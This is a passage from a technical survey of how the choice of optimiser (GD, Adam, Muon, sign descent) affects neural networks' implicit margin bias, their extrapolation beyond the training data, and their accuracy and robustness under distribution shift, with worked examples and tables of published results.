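Wang and colleagues had proved their theorem for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. Scaling up the weights of such a network doesn't change its predicted labels, so the labels again depend only on the direction of the weights. Gronich and Vardi extended the $\epsilon$-free theory to smooth homogeneous networks and included Muon.

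Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis had already shown in 2025 that, for a linear classifier with several classes, Muon maximises the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Gronich and Vardi prove that in a network with several weight matrices, the relevant norm for Muon is the largest singular value in any of them. For Adam, the relevant norm is still the largest single weight.

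Muon usually trains the weight matrices and Adam the remaining parameters. The norm is then the larger of two quantities: the largest singular value in the Muon part multiplied by the ratio of Adam's base learning rate to Muon's, and the largest weight in the Adam part. Changing only one of the learning rates therefore changes which solution the combined method is biased towards, even after unlimited training.

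These results are weaker than the linear ones because the margin problem for a network is not convex. The theorems guarantee only that the limit satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution but also at others, so two optimisers with the same norm could converge to different solutions. The proofs also assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the learning rate falls faster than $t^{-(1 - 1/L)}$.

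Gronich and Vardi tested the prediction by training networks with one hidden layer to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd, until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Each type of optimiser ended with the largest margin in its own norm: normalised GD in the Euclidean norm, Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) in the maximum-coordinate norm, and Muon in the singular-value norm. They had to set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-20}$ to keep it negligible at such a small loss. The pattern was the same with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. The proof would cover ReLU networks, which are not smooth, only under an extra condition that appeared to fail in this experiment, so the theory doesn't yet explain the ReLU result.

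### Small batches change Adam's bias

All these theorems for Adam assume that each step uses the full training set. Nacson and colleagues showed in 2019 that SGD still maximises the Euclidean margin at any batch size. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, found that the solution Adam converges to can depend on the batch size.

Adam hardly moves a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign. With small batches, this happens when different training examples give the weight gradients of opposite sign. If two examples give gradients of 4 and −3, full-batch Adam uses only their average of 0.5 and moves the weight by about $\eta$ per step. With one example per batch, and with Adam averaging over many steps, the weight moves by only about $0.14\eta$ per step.

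Baek and colleagues consider data in which all the entries of an example have the same absolute value, such as $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, $(2, 2, 2, -2)$ and $(3, 3, -3, -3)$. With a batch size of one, Adam's denominator is then equal for all weights, so Adam loses its adaptivity and converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier, whereas full-batch Adam converges to the maximum-coordinate one. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with a batch size of one converged to neither, but came closer to the Euclidean one than full-batch Adam did. On a third dataset, Adam with a batch size of one kept the maximum-coordinate bias. Signum keeps that bias at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to one, because it averages the gradients before taking the sign.

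So knowing which optimiser was used is not enough to determine the bias. Adam can have a Euclidean bias if $\epsilon$ is large, if the batches are small and the data suitable, or if training runs for an enormous number of steps.

### Whether the geometry affects accuracy

A larger margin in some norm matters only if it improves predictions. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, calculated whether it does for a linear classifier with many classes. Each class has a random mean, and its examples scatter around that mean equally in all directions. The comparison includes row-normalised GD, which divides each class's part of the gradient by that part's Euclidean length.

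With enough dimensions, row-normalised GD has higher accuracy on new examples than full-batch Adam and Muon. Its weight vector for each class points along the class mean, which is the best direction for data of this kind. Adam's weight vector points along the signs of the mean, about 37 degrees away. Muon equalises the singular values of the matrix of class means, which also distorts the directions of its weight vectors. The ratio of Adam's error rate to that of row-normalised GD grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, although both error rates go to zero.

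The ranking can reverse when some coordinates vary much more than others between classes and the noise is larger in those same coordinates. A Euclidean method gives the noisy coordinates too much weight, while Adam evens them out, and Kim and colleagues show that Adam can then be more accurate. Applying the same random rotation to the class means and the noise restores the advantage of row-normalised GD. Adam's bias depends on the choice of coordinates, as in the example with $(2, 1)$, so it improves accuracy when the coordinates carry information about scale and reduces it otherwise.

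### Where real training departs from the theorems

The margin theorems describe training on separable data that continues until the loss approaches zero. Small image classifiers can come close to this, but language models generally do not, because the next word of a text is often uncertain. For a linear model, if the data are not separable and the inputs span the whole space, the logistic loss has a single minimum, and every optimiser that converges to it gives the same classifier. A large network may still have many minima, but the margin theorems no longer identify which one training reaches.

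Engineers also train for a fixed number of steps and reduce the learning rate to almost zero, whereas the theorems apply only when the learning rates add up to infinity. When training stops early, much of the network's behaviour may still depend on its starting weights and the order in which it learned different patterns.

Common architectures violate the conditions on the network, because biases in several layers and skip connections generally make it non-homogeneous, and ReLU is not smooth. The theorem on Muon assumes an exact singular value decomposition, which working versions only approximate. Nearly all training uses small batches, and the full-batch results on Adam can then fail even in a linear model.

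## From 2020: what networks predict outside the range of their training data

Some of what a network predicts outside its training range follows from its architecture, whatever weights it ends up with. The optimiser can only influence the rest. The division is easiest to see in a network with one input, one hidden layer and the ReLU activation:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{relu}(w_i x + b_i).$$

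Each hidden unit is zero on one side of the point $-b_i/w_i$ and a straight line on the other, so the network's graph bends only at these points, its kinks. To the right of the last kink, no unit switches on or off, so the graph is a straight line whose slope is the sum of $a_i w_i$ over the units with positive $w_i$. This holds for any weights, and so for any optimiser. Training can affect only the line's slope, its height and where it begins.

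In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that the output of a ReLU network, whatever its depth or number of inputs, approaches a straight line along every ray from the origin. With the tanh activation, which levels off for large inputs, the output approaches a constant, so neither kind of network can continue a sine wave indefinitely.

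Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation function called Snake, which adds a periodic term to a straight line: $x + \frac{1}{a}\sin^2(ax)$. A Snake network trained on part of a sine wave continued it with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. They also proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any well-behaved periodic function on the entire number line. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) repeated their set-up and found that training often drove the frequency as high as possible and missed the weights that match the function.

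### How soon the straight line begins

A wide ReLU network could have kinks far outside its data, so knowing that it is eventually straight doesn't tell us what it predicts just past the edge. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how quickly the line sets in. Their theorem covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error by GD in the very wide limit: infinitely many units, random starting weights of a particular scale, and infinitesimal steps. For every direction $v$ there is a slope $\beta_v$ such that

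$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

and the network's slope is within $\varepsilon$ of $\beta_v$ once $t$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$.

An infinitely wide network has kinks at every distance, so the argument about a last kink doesn't apply. But with normally distributed starting weights and biases, the share of units whose kink lies beyond distance $t$ falls roughly as $1/t$, and in this limit training hardly moves the kinks. The $1/t$ rate agrees with the theorem.

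To test ordinary networks, Xu and colleagues trained them on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network they chose 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training region and extending outward by ten times its size. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation. They used both SGD and Adam, so the early straightening is not limited to the GD covered by the theorem.

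The networks therefore failed to extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered all directions from the origin. In the limit of very wide networks, $2d$ examples are enough for a linear function of $d$ inputs if they consist of $d$ perpendicular vectors and their negatives. A linear model would need only the $d$ vectors, but a ReLU network can bend at the origin, so training only on positive inputs does not determine its slope on the negative side. In the experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive, always negative or constant during training.

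Changing the features can turn a hard extrapolation into a linear one. Xu and colleagues trained a graph network, which computes interactions between pairs of objects, to predict how bodies move under gravity. Given masses, positions and velocities, it failed on masses and distances outside the training range. It did better when they also supplied, for each pair, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This adds no information, but the network then only has to learn sums and multiples of its inputs. Similarly, a graph network that takes minima over neighbouring nodes can find shortest paths in larger graphs than it was trained on, because the only other operation it needs is addition.

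### Images and text: a return to a constant

Linear tails occur when an input grows along a ray. A blurred photograph or a review of an unfamiliar product can be unusual without any change in numerical size. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions on such inputs often drift towards a constant, which is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that best prediction is a probability of 10% for each class.

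The researchers observed this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training set. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the predictions came to the constant. Some of the networks also predicted their own uncertainty, which grew as the inputs became stranger, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

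Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. After training, the weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions, and the activations for familiar inputs lie largely along them. Activations for unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases account for most of the output. When they set the activations near the end of the network to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

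The loss function influences what a network does on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, networks learned to predict rewards, which were 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward is −3.5 for any fixed label and 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions return to these averages on unfamiliar inputs will abstain. The optimiser may also matter, since optimisers can differ in how many directions the trained weights use, but these experiments did not test that conjecture.

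### Kinks that training can and cannot move

The architecture limits how a network can extrapolate, but two networks that fit the training data exactly can still make different predictions outside its range. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ both pass through the training points $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and both are straight lines beyond $x = 1$. At $x = 3$, the first gives 3 and the second gives 1.

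The optimiser can affect the tail even in a network with two fixed hidden units, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5)$, that trains only their output weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, starting from zero. This network fits both points exactly when $a_1 + 0.5a_2 = 1$. The gradient always points along $(1, 0.5)$, so GD stops at $(0.8, 0.4)$. Sign descent with small steps moves both weights equally and stops at $(2/3, 2/3)$. Adam with a negligible $\epsilon$ reaches the same solution as sign descent, because the two gradients shrink in proportion and Adam divides out their relative size. Muon reaches GD's solution, because a matrix with a single row has only one singular value, so Muon only rescales the whole gradient. At $x = 3$, GD and Muon predict 3.4, and sign descent and Adam predict about 3.67.

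The disagreement depends on how sparse the data are. If the training points filled the interval from 0 to 1, every exact fit would agree throughout it, including on the slope at 1. All four optimisers would then reach the same weights in this small network. In a larger network, their fits could differ beyond 1 only because of kinks there.

Now add a third unit, $a_3\,\mathrm{relu}(wx + b)$, with $w = 1$ and $b = -2$, which puts its kink at $x = 2$. For every input between 0 and 1, the value inside the ReLU is negative, so the unit outputs zero. Small changes to $a_3$, $w$ or $b$ leave the output at zero, so all three gradients are zero on every batch and the unit is dormant.

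SGD multiplies these zero gradients by the learning rate, so the unit does not change. In Adam, both running averages stay at zero, so the step is $0/(0 + \epsilon) = 0$. Muon does not update the unit either. It strengthens the weak directions of a gradient, but it raises only singular values that are not zero. If a unit's row in the gradient matrix is zero, the same row of $UV^\top$ is zero, and the same is true of columns. The polynomial that practical implementations of Muon use also preserves zero rows and columns.

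At $x = 3$ the dormant unit adds $a_3$ to the prediction, and $a_3$ still has its random starting value. If that value is −0.5, GD's prediction falls from 3.4 to 2.9 and Adam's from 3.67 to 3.17. This change of 0.5 is larger than the difference of 0.27 between the two optimisers' predictions.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* includes an experiment in which a network with six hidden units learned $2x + 1$ from inputs between 0 and 1.98. When all six kinks started at 1, training moved them all and the test error fell steadily. When one started at 2, just outside the data, it never moved and the test error stayed higher.

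Units that are active on the data, as well as dormant ones, can have kinks beyond it. The unit $\mathrm{relu}(2 - x)$ has its kink at 2 but is active throughout the interval from 0 to 1, so training can change it. For example, $2 - \mathrm{relu}(2 - x)$ equals $x$ on the data and stays at 2 from $x = 2$ onwards. An optimiser can affect predictions beyond the data by dividing the slope differently between units that are active to the left of their kinks and units that are active to the right, even if the fit on the data is the same.

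The choice of optimiser can also affect which units become dormant, since kinks move during training and may leave the range of the data. Plain SGD stops changing a dormant unit at once. SGD with momentum and Adam keep changing it for a while using old gradients, adding about nine steps' worth of movement at the usual momentum setting of 0.9. In a deeper network, a dormant unit can become active again because the layers before it are still changing.

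Weight decay acts on dormant units because it needs no gradient from the data. If the decay is applied separately from the gradient update, as in AdamW, then at $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ the output weight $a_3$ halves about every 69,000 steps with any optimiser. If the decay applies to $w$ but not to the bias $b$, the kink at $-b/w$ also moves away from the data.

The older form of decay, which adds $\lambda a_3$ to the gradient, has a very different effect in Adam. For a dormant unit, this term is the entire gradient. Adam divides the gradient by its recent magnitude, so at first the weight moves towards zero by about $\eta$ per step, almost regardless of $\lambda$. A weight that starts at 1 halves in fewer than 1,000 steps. Two runs described as "Adam with weight decay" can therefore have different tails, with only one still reflecting the random initialisation.

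### Comparisons that change the optimiser

Nonnenmacher and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, an adaptive method's matrix $D$ can change which exact fit training reaches. They also note that a suitable $D$ can produce any exact fit that is linear in the network's features, up to small remainders. As with linear classifiers, the batch size changes the result for adaptive methods but hardly changes it for SGD.

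The theorem applies to inputs inside the unit ball, where the training inputs also lie, so it doesn't establish how networks trained by GD and by an adaptive method differ far from the origin along a ray. The features of a very wide ReLU network become linear there, which suggests that both networks also become linear, with different slopes.

Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, compared optimisers on a gap within the data rather than the region beyond its ends. They trained networks with 200 hidden ReLU units on the function $|x|$, using 15 points between 1 and 2 and their mirror images, then examined the predictions between −1 and 1. The slope has to change from −1 to +1 across this gap. Every convex curve that fits the data bends by the same total amount there, so the usual measure of smoothness for such networks doesn't favour any of them.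 For example, $|x|$ and $\max(|x|, 1)$ both fit the data, but at $x = 0$ the first equals 0 and the second equals 1.

The optimisers were GD, GD with momentum, Adam and L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. With small starting weights and no weight decay, the solutions were close to $|x|$. Larger starting weights and stronger decay brought them closer to $\max(|x|, 1)$. Large starting weights without decay often gave curves that were not convex, whichever optimiser was used. Park and colleagues concluded that the starting weights and the decay had far more influence than the optimiser. They judged this by eye from plots of one representative run for each optimiser and setting, rather than by measuring effect sizes.

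In a second experiment, networks with up to 31 inputs had to output 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere outside the unit ball. SGD, momentum and Adam all produced a bump of nearly the same shape when averaged over directions. Adam's bump varied more with direction, as expected from an optimiser that treats each coordinate separately. In 31 dimensions, the sum of squared weights was about ten times larger with Adam than with the other two, so comparing weight norms alone would have exaggerated how much the networks' outputs differed.

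### Step size and curvature

Changing a single optimiser's learning rate can also change which solutions it can reach. Near a minimum where the loss is $\frac{s}{2}w^2$, GD multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta s$ at each step. If the curvature $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so $w$ jumps from side to side and moves further from the minimum each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, GD cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 20. This fits the earlier observation by Cortesi and colleagues that the curvature rose when they reduced the learning rate of a network trained with SGD.

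Mulayoff and colleagues showed in 2021 that this limit restricts how much the function computed by a one-input ReLU network can bend. At a minimum where GD can settle, a weighted integral of $|f''(x)|$ over the input range stays below a bound that shrinks as the learning rate grows, so larger steps force smoother functions.

Nacson, Mulayoff and Ongie (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with multiple inputs. They also found a function that networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well if the step size stays above some fixed value. A network with two hidden layers can represent the same function at a stable minimum. Networks with one hidden layer can still approximate sufficiently smooth functions.

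These results assumed an exact fit. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) removes that assumption and shows that when the labels are noisy, every exact fit is a very sharp minimum, so gradient descent with large steps cannot settle on one.

That could help extrapolation, because noise at the end of the range can ruin the slope of the tail. If the last two inputs are 0.01 apart and noise changes the difference between their labels by 0.1, the slope of a line through both will be off by 10. But the limit on bending is weakest near the edge, where it would help most, because a unit whose kink lies just inside the edge is active on only a few training points and so contributes little to the curvature of the loss.

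The limit on curvature does not constrain what the network predicts outside the range of its training data. The functions $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x - 2)$ are identical on data between 0 and 1. The second function's extra unit is inactive on this data and adds nothing to the curvature of the loss, so both solutions are equally stable at every step size. But at $x = 3$ they predict 3 and 2, respectively. The theorems also concern gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step, so the same nominal learning rate implies a different limit on curvature.

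### A trained network as a sum over its training examples

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos derived a formula that seemed to settle whether networks can extrapolate at all. During training with very small steps, each example pushes the weights in a direction that reduces its own error. The effect of this push on the output at another input $x$ depends on how similar the output's gradients are at the two inputs:

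$$K_t(x, x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f_t(x),\, \nabla_\theta f_t(x') \big\rangle .$$

Here $f_t$ is the network at time $t$ and $\theta$ stands for all its weights. Adding up the effects of all $N$ examples over the whole of training gives

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T K_t(x, x_n)\,\ell'\big(f_t(x_n), y_n\big)\,dt ,$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The trained network is its untrained self plus a weighted sum over the training examples.

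Domingos concluded that such networks are approximately kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with stored examples. On this view, the networks should work near their training data, but there is no reason to expect them to work far from it.

In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) examined Domingos's argument. In a standard kernel machine, each stored example has a fixed coefficient. In Domingos's version, the coefficient also depends on the new input $x$, which makes the comparison with those examples harder to interpret. Only the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine.

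The formula also holds for models that extrapolate perfectly. In linear regression, $K(x, x')$ is $x \cdot x'$, which grows as $x$ moves away from the data. A one-input linear model trained on the single point $(1, 1)$ predicts 100 at $x = 100$. This prediction is a weighted sum with one term, the training label 1 multiplied by a weight of 100. Unlike an average, a weighted sum can fall outside the range of the training labels. The formula alone therefore cannot rule out extrapolation, and whether a network extrapolates depends on its kernel.

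Courtois and colleagues nevertheless largely agreed with Domingos because of their experiments. The task was to fill in a shape given its outline. A simple algorithm does this one row at a time by moving from left to right, counting the outline marks, and filling in the pixels where the count is odd. They designed a network that could carry out this algorithm exactly on rows of 128 pixels and trained it on rows with 10 marks. If its layers were wide enough, it learned the algorithm and had an error of $10^{-7}$ on rows with 20 marks.

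Slightly changing the filter size in one layer stopped training from converging. A version with extra layers converged, but its error was about $10^{-3}$ with 10 marks and $10^{-2}$ with 20. On whole images, a standard architecture reached 99.8% overlap with the correct shapes in ordinary tests but only 51% on one far more complicated outline. These failures show that training often fails to find an algorithm that the network could represent. The formula does not rule out finding it, since the first network did.

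One of their results is weak evidence that Adam extrapolates better than GD. In a simpler task, a network had to decide whether the middle pixel of a 64-pixel row lay inside the shape. With two marks per row, GD found a solution that was right on all 2,016 possible inputs. With more marks, networks trained by GD lost accuracy outside the training set, and switching to Adam fixed this. The researchers mention this only in passing and give no error figures. It is also unclear whether the unseen rows had more marks than the training rows, and Adam may have done better only because it got further in the same number of steps.

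At the time, Courtois and colleagues could not derive the formula for Adam. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* did so in 2026, along with versions for SGD, momentum and RMSProp. With momentum, each example's influence carries on after the step in which it arose and fades exponentially. With Adam and RMSProp, the measure of similarity changes as well:

$$K^{P}_t(x, x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f_t(x),\, P_t^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f_t(x') \big\rangle .$$

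Here $P_t$ is a diagonal matrix that contains the recent size of each weight's gradient. Dividing by it increases the influence of weights whose gradients have been small, so two inputs that are similar for a network trained with SGD can be less similar for one trained with Adam.

The network with the fixed units $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5)$ shows the effect in numbers. The gradient of its output with respect to the two output weights is $(1, 0.5)$ at the training input $x = 1$ and $(3, 2.5)$ at $x = 3$. The point $(0, 0)$ has no influence because the gradient there is zero. The prediction at $x = 3$ is then the similarity between inputs 3 and 1, divided by the similarity of input 1 to itself. For GD this is

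$$\frac{3 \cdot 1 + 2.5 \cdot 0.5}{1 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5} = \frac{4.25}{1.25} = 3.4 .$$

For Adam, $P$ is proportional to the gradient sizes 1 and 0.5, and dividing by them gives

$$\frac{3 \cdot 1/1 + 2.5 \cdot 0.5/0.5}{1 \cdot 1/1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5/0.5} = \frac{5.5}{1.5} \approx 3.67 .$$

These are the same two predictions as before. The optimiser has changed how strongly the example at 1 influences the prediction at 3.

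The general theorems are less exact than this example. They describe the expected output over random batches, with some error. The error shrinks in proportion to the learning rate for SGD, but only in proportion to its square root for Adam. The theorems don't cover Muon, and they require a smooth activation, so they don't strictly apply to ReLU networks.

A dormant unit adds nothing to the sum under either measure of similarity, because its gradient is zero at every training input and stays zero when divided by $P$. It affects the prediction at $x = 3$ only through $f_0$, the network before training.

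## Large comparisons under distribution shift, 2022 to 2023

Linear models and small networks show that the optimiser can change predictions away from the training data, but they don't show how large the effect is for networks that classify real photographs or text. To measure it, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues trained more than 20,000 networks with five optimisers and tested them under distribution shift (*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2022). The non-adaptive optimisers were SGD, SGD with momentum, and Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. The adaptive ones were RMSProp and Adam.

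### Ten datasets and a wide search

Seven of the ten datasets belong to DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks. Each dataset contains images from several sources, called domains, and the researchers held out one domain for testing. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, cartoons, sketches and art, and the networks had to classify the art after training on the other three.

Two text datasets come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. In Amazon-WILDS, a network predicts the star rating of a review, and the score is its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. In CivilComments-WILDS, it classifies online comments as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by the demographic identity they mention, and the score is the accuracy on the worst group. The tenth dataset is the Backgrounds Challenge, which tests networks trained on ImageNet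 photographs on recognising objects whose backgrounds come from other photographs.

Naganuma and colleagues tuned the optimisers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick the next settings to try. They tuned for accuracy on validation data from the training domains. Each optimiser got between 200 and 1,160 trials per dataset, but they ran only momentum and Adam on the Backgrounds Challenge, where training one network took 256 GPU hours. The search covered learning rate, weight decay, momentum and, for the adaptive methods, $\epsilon$ between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-3}$. They kept $\epsilon$ this small so that Adam would not behave like momentum, as it could in the experiments of Choi and colleagues.

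The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted data. The "best model" columns show the best network, which the researchers picked using the test results. The "top ten" columns show the mean accuracy of the ten networks with the highest validation accuracy, which is closer to what an engineer without labelled test data could achieve.

| Dataset | New in the test data | Best model, non-adaptive | Best model, adaptive | Top ten, momentum | Top ten, Adam |
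|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | photo collection | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
| PACS | art | 89.6 | 89.3 | 85.6 | 82.4 |
| Office-Home | art | 65.0 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| TerraIncognita | camera location | 63.2 | 62.3 | 44.7 | 41.8 |
| DomainNet | clip art | 62.2 | 58.5 | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | background | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 75.6 |
| Amazon-WILDS | reviewer | 54.7 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
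| CivilComments-WILDS | worst group | 60.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 33.1 |
| RotatedMNIST | rotation angle | 95.4 | 96.4 | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| ColoredMNIST | reversed colours | 40.6 | 89.3 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

Among the top ten networks, momentum led Adam on eight of the ten datasets. Seven of those leads were between 0.3 and 3.4 percentage points, and the eighth, on CivilComments, was 17 points. The gap between the best single networks was often smaller. On PACS, one Adam network out of 412 came within 0.3 points of the best momentum network, but Adam networks with high validation accuracy typically did worse.

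Adam might have scored lower on shifted data because it had learned the task less well, so Naganuma and colleagues sorted the networks into ten bins by validation accuracy and compared those in the highest bin. In that bin, momentum led Adam by 7.7 points on PACS, 5.8 on the Backgrounds Challenge and 21 on CivilComments. They also checked whether Adam had overfitted because it trains faster, but stopping it earlier made little difference on the three photographic datasets they examined.

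Some of these gaps depend heavily on other choices. On PACS, three Adam runs that differed only in random seed scored between 81.2% and 87.1%, a spread larger than Adam's average deficit. Momentum led on PACS by 3.1 points with ordinary training, but by less than one point with each of three training objectives designed for distribution shift. On CivilComments, the best momentum network led by 10.9 points when the learning rate declined linearly, but by only 3.5 when it stayed constant. The declining schedule added about ten points to momentum's score and 2.5 to Adam's. On Amazon-WILDS, both reached 54.7% with a cosine schedule.

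The hyperparameter search may have favoured some optimisers over others. All five had the same upper limit of 0.01 on the learning rate, which is low for plain SGD and high for Adam. Adam also had more settings to tune, so a random choice of settings was more likely to be poor. This matters less for the top ten networks than for the averages over all trials, on which the study also relies.

The exception on ColoredMNIST is weaker evidence for adaptive methods than it appears. The task is to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but 15% of the labels are wrong, and a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does. In the test data, the relation between colour and label is reversed. A network that uses only shape would be right 85% of the time, and one that uses only colour about 10%. Networks trained with non-adaptive methods learned the colours, while those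 trained with adaptive methods memorised the training set, including the wrong labels, and so depended less on colour. But the best RMSProp network scored 89.3%, which is more than a perfect shape rule could score, so it probably used colour in reverse by chance. Only the test results could have identified that network. Among networks picked by validation accuracy, both momentum and Adam scored about 10%.

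Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Flatness Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, that Adam, DomainBed's default optimiser, is not the best choice for most of the benchmark's datasets or for most training methods that target distribution shift.

### How accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on shifted data

An earlier result had suggested that the optimiser should make no separate difference under distribution shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, on pairs of familiar and shifted test sets. For many pairs, the accuracies $a_{\text{ID}}$ on familiar data and $a_{\text{OOD}}$ on shifted data lay almost exactly on a line:

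$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{ID}}).$$

The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as from 50% to 84%. The line explained 99.7% of the variation for CIFAR-10 and a newer collection of similar photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from different years. Changing the optimisation settings moved a model along the line but not away from it. If this held for every shift, an optimiser could improve accuracy on shifted data only by improving accuracy on familiar data.

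Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions. One was CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. Another was a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where networks with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals used in training scored between about 50% and 95% on images from a new hospital.

Naganuma and colleagues found three patterns in how accuracy on shifted data changes with validation accuracy on familiar data across their larger set of shifts. With linear returns, as on DomainNet, each gain in validation accuracy brings a proportional gain on shifted data. With increasing returns, as on PACS and the other DomainBed datasets, the last few points of validation accuracy bring the largest gains on shifted data. With diminishing returns, as on CivilComments, accuracy on shifted data levels off while validation accuracy is still rising.

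Miller and colleagues' straight line on the probit scale can look like increasing returns when plotted in ordinary percentages. If $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, raising accuracy on familiar data from 50% to 84% raises accuracy on shifted data by 34 points, from 16% to 50%. The next 34 points, from 50% to 84%, require a gain of only 14 points on familiar data. Naganuma and colleagues replotted their results on the probit scale to check for this, and some relationships, including ones with diminishing returns, were still curved.

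Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels together with nuisance features (parts of the input that carry no information about the label) are enough to cause this. They proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under such a shift. A model can use nuisance features to fit wrong labels, and this barely reduces its accuracy until those features change.

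### Similar test accuracy, different robustness

Nuisance features can also lead two optimisers to different results when the labels are clean. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. They chose the learning rates by validation accuracy and trained each network three times. They then altered the test images with Gaussian noise, with the most harmful change of limited total size (the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels), or with the most harmful change that alters no pixel by more than a set amount.

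The table shows percentage accuracy on the original test images and the average across the three kinds of altered images. For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, which have about a hundred classes each, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's first five guesses.

| Dataset | Original, SGD | Original, Adam | Original, RMSProp | Altered, SGD | Altered, Adam | Altered, RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
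| MNIST | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.0 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.2 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 63.2 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.7 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| SVHN | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 69.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| Caltech101 | 86.0 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 71.4 | 55.0 | 53.2 |
| Imagenette | 89.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 67.6 | 58.9 | 58.0 |

Adam matched or slightly beat SGD on the original images, but SGD beat Adam by 3.5 to 16.4 points on the altered ones. Noise alone could produce a much larger gap. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SGD scored 67.2% and Adam 29.1% under noise with a variance of 0.05. With the weakest noise, however, Adam was slightly ahead on MNIST and SVHN. SGD with momentum behaved much like plain SGD.

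These networks did not use batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations within each batch. When Ma and colleagues added it, SGD's lead over Adam under moderate noise fell from 14.7 points to 1.5 on CIFAR-100, though on Imagenette it was still 22 points. The gap in robustness to noise therefore depends on the architecture as well as the optimiser.

### Why noise harms one network more than the other

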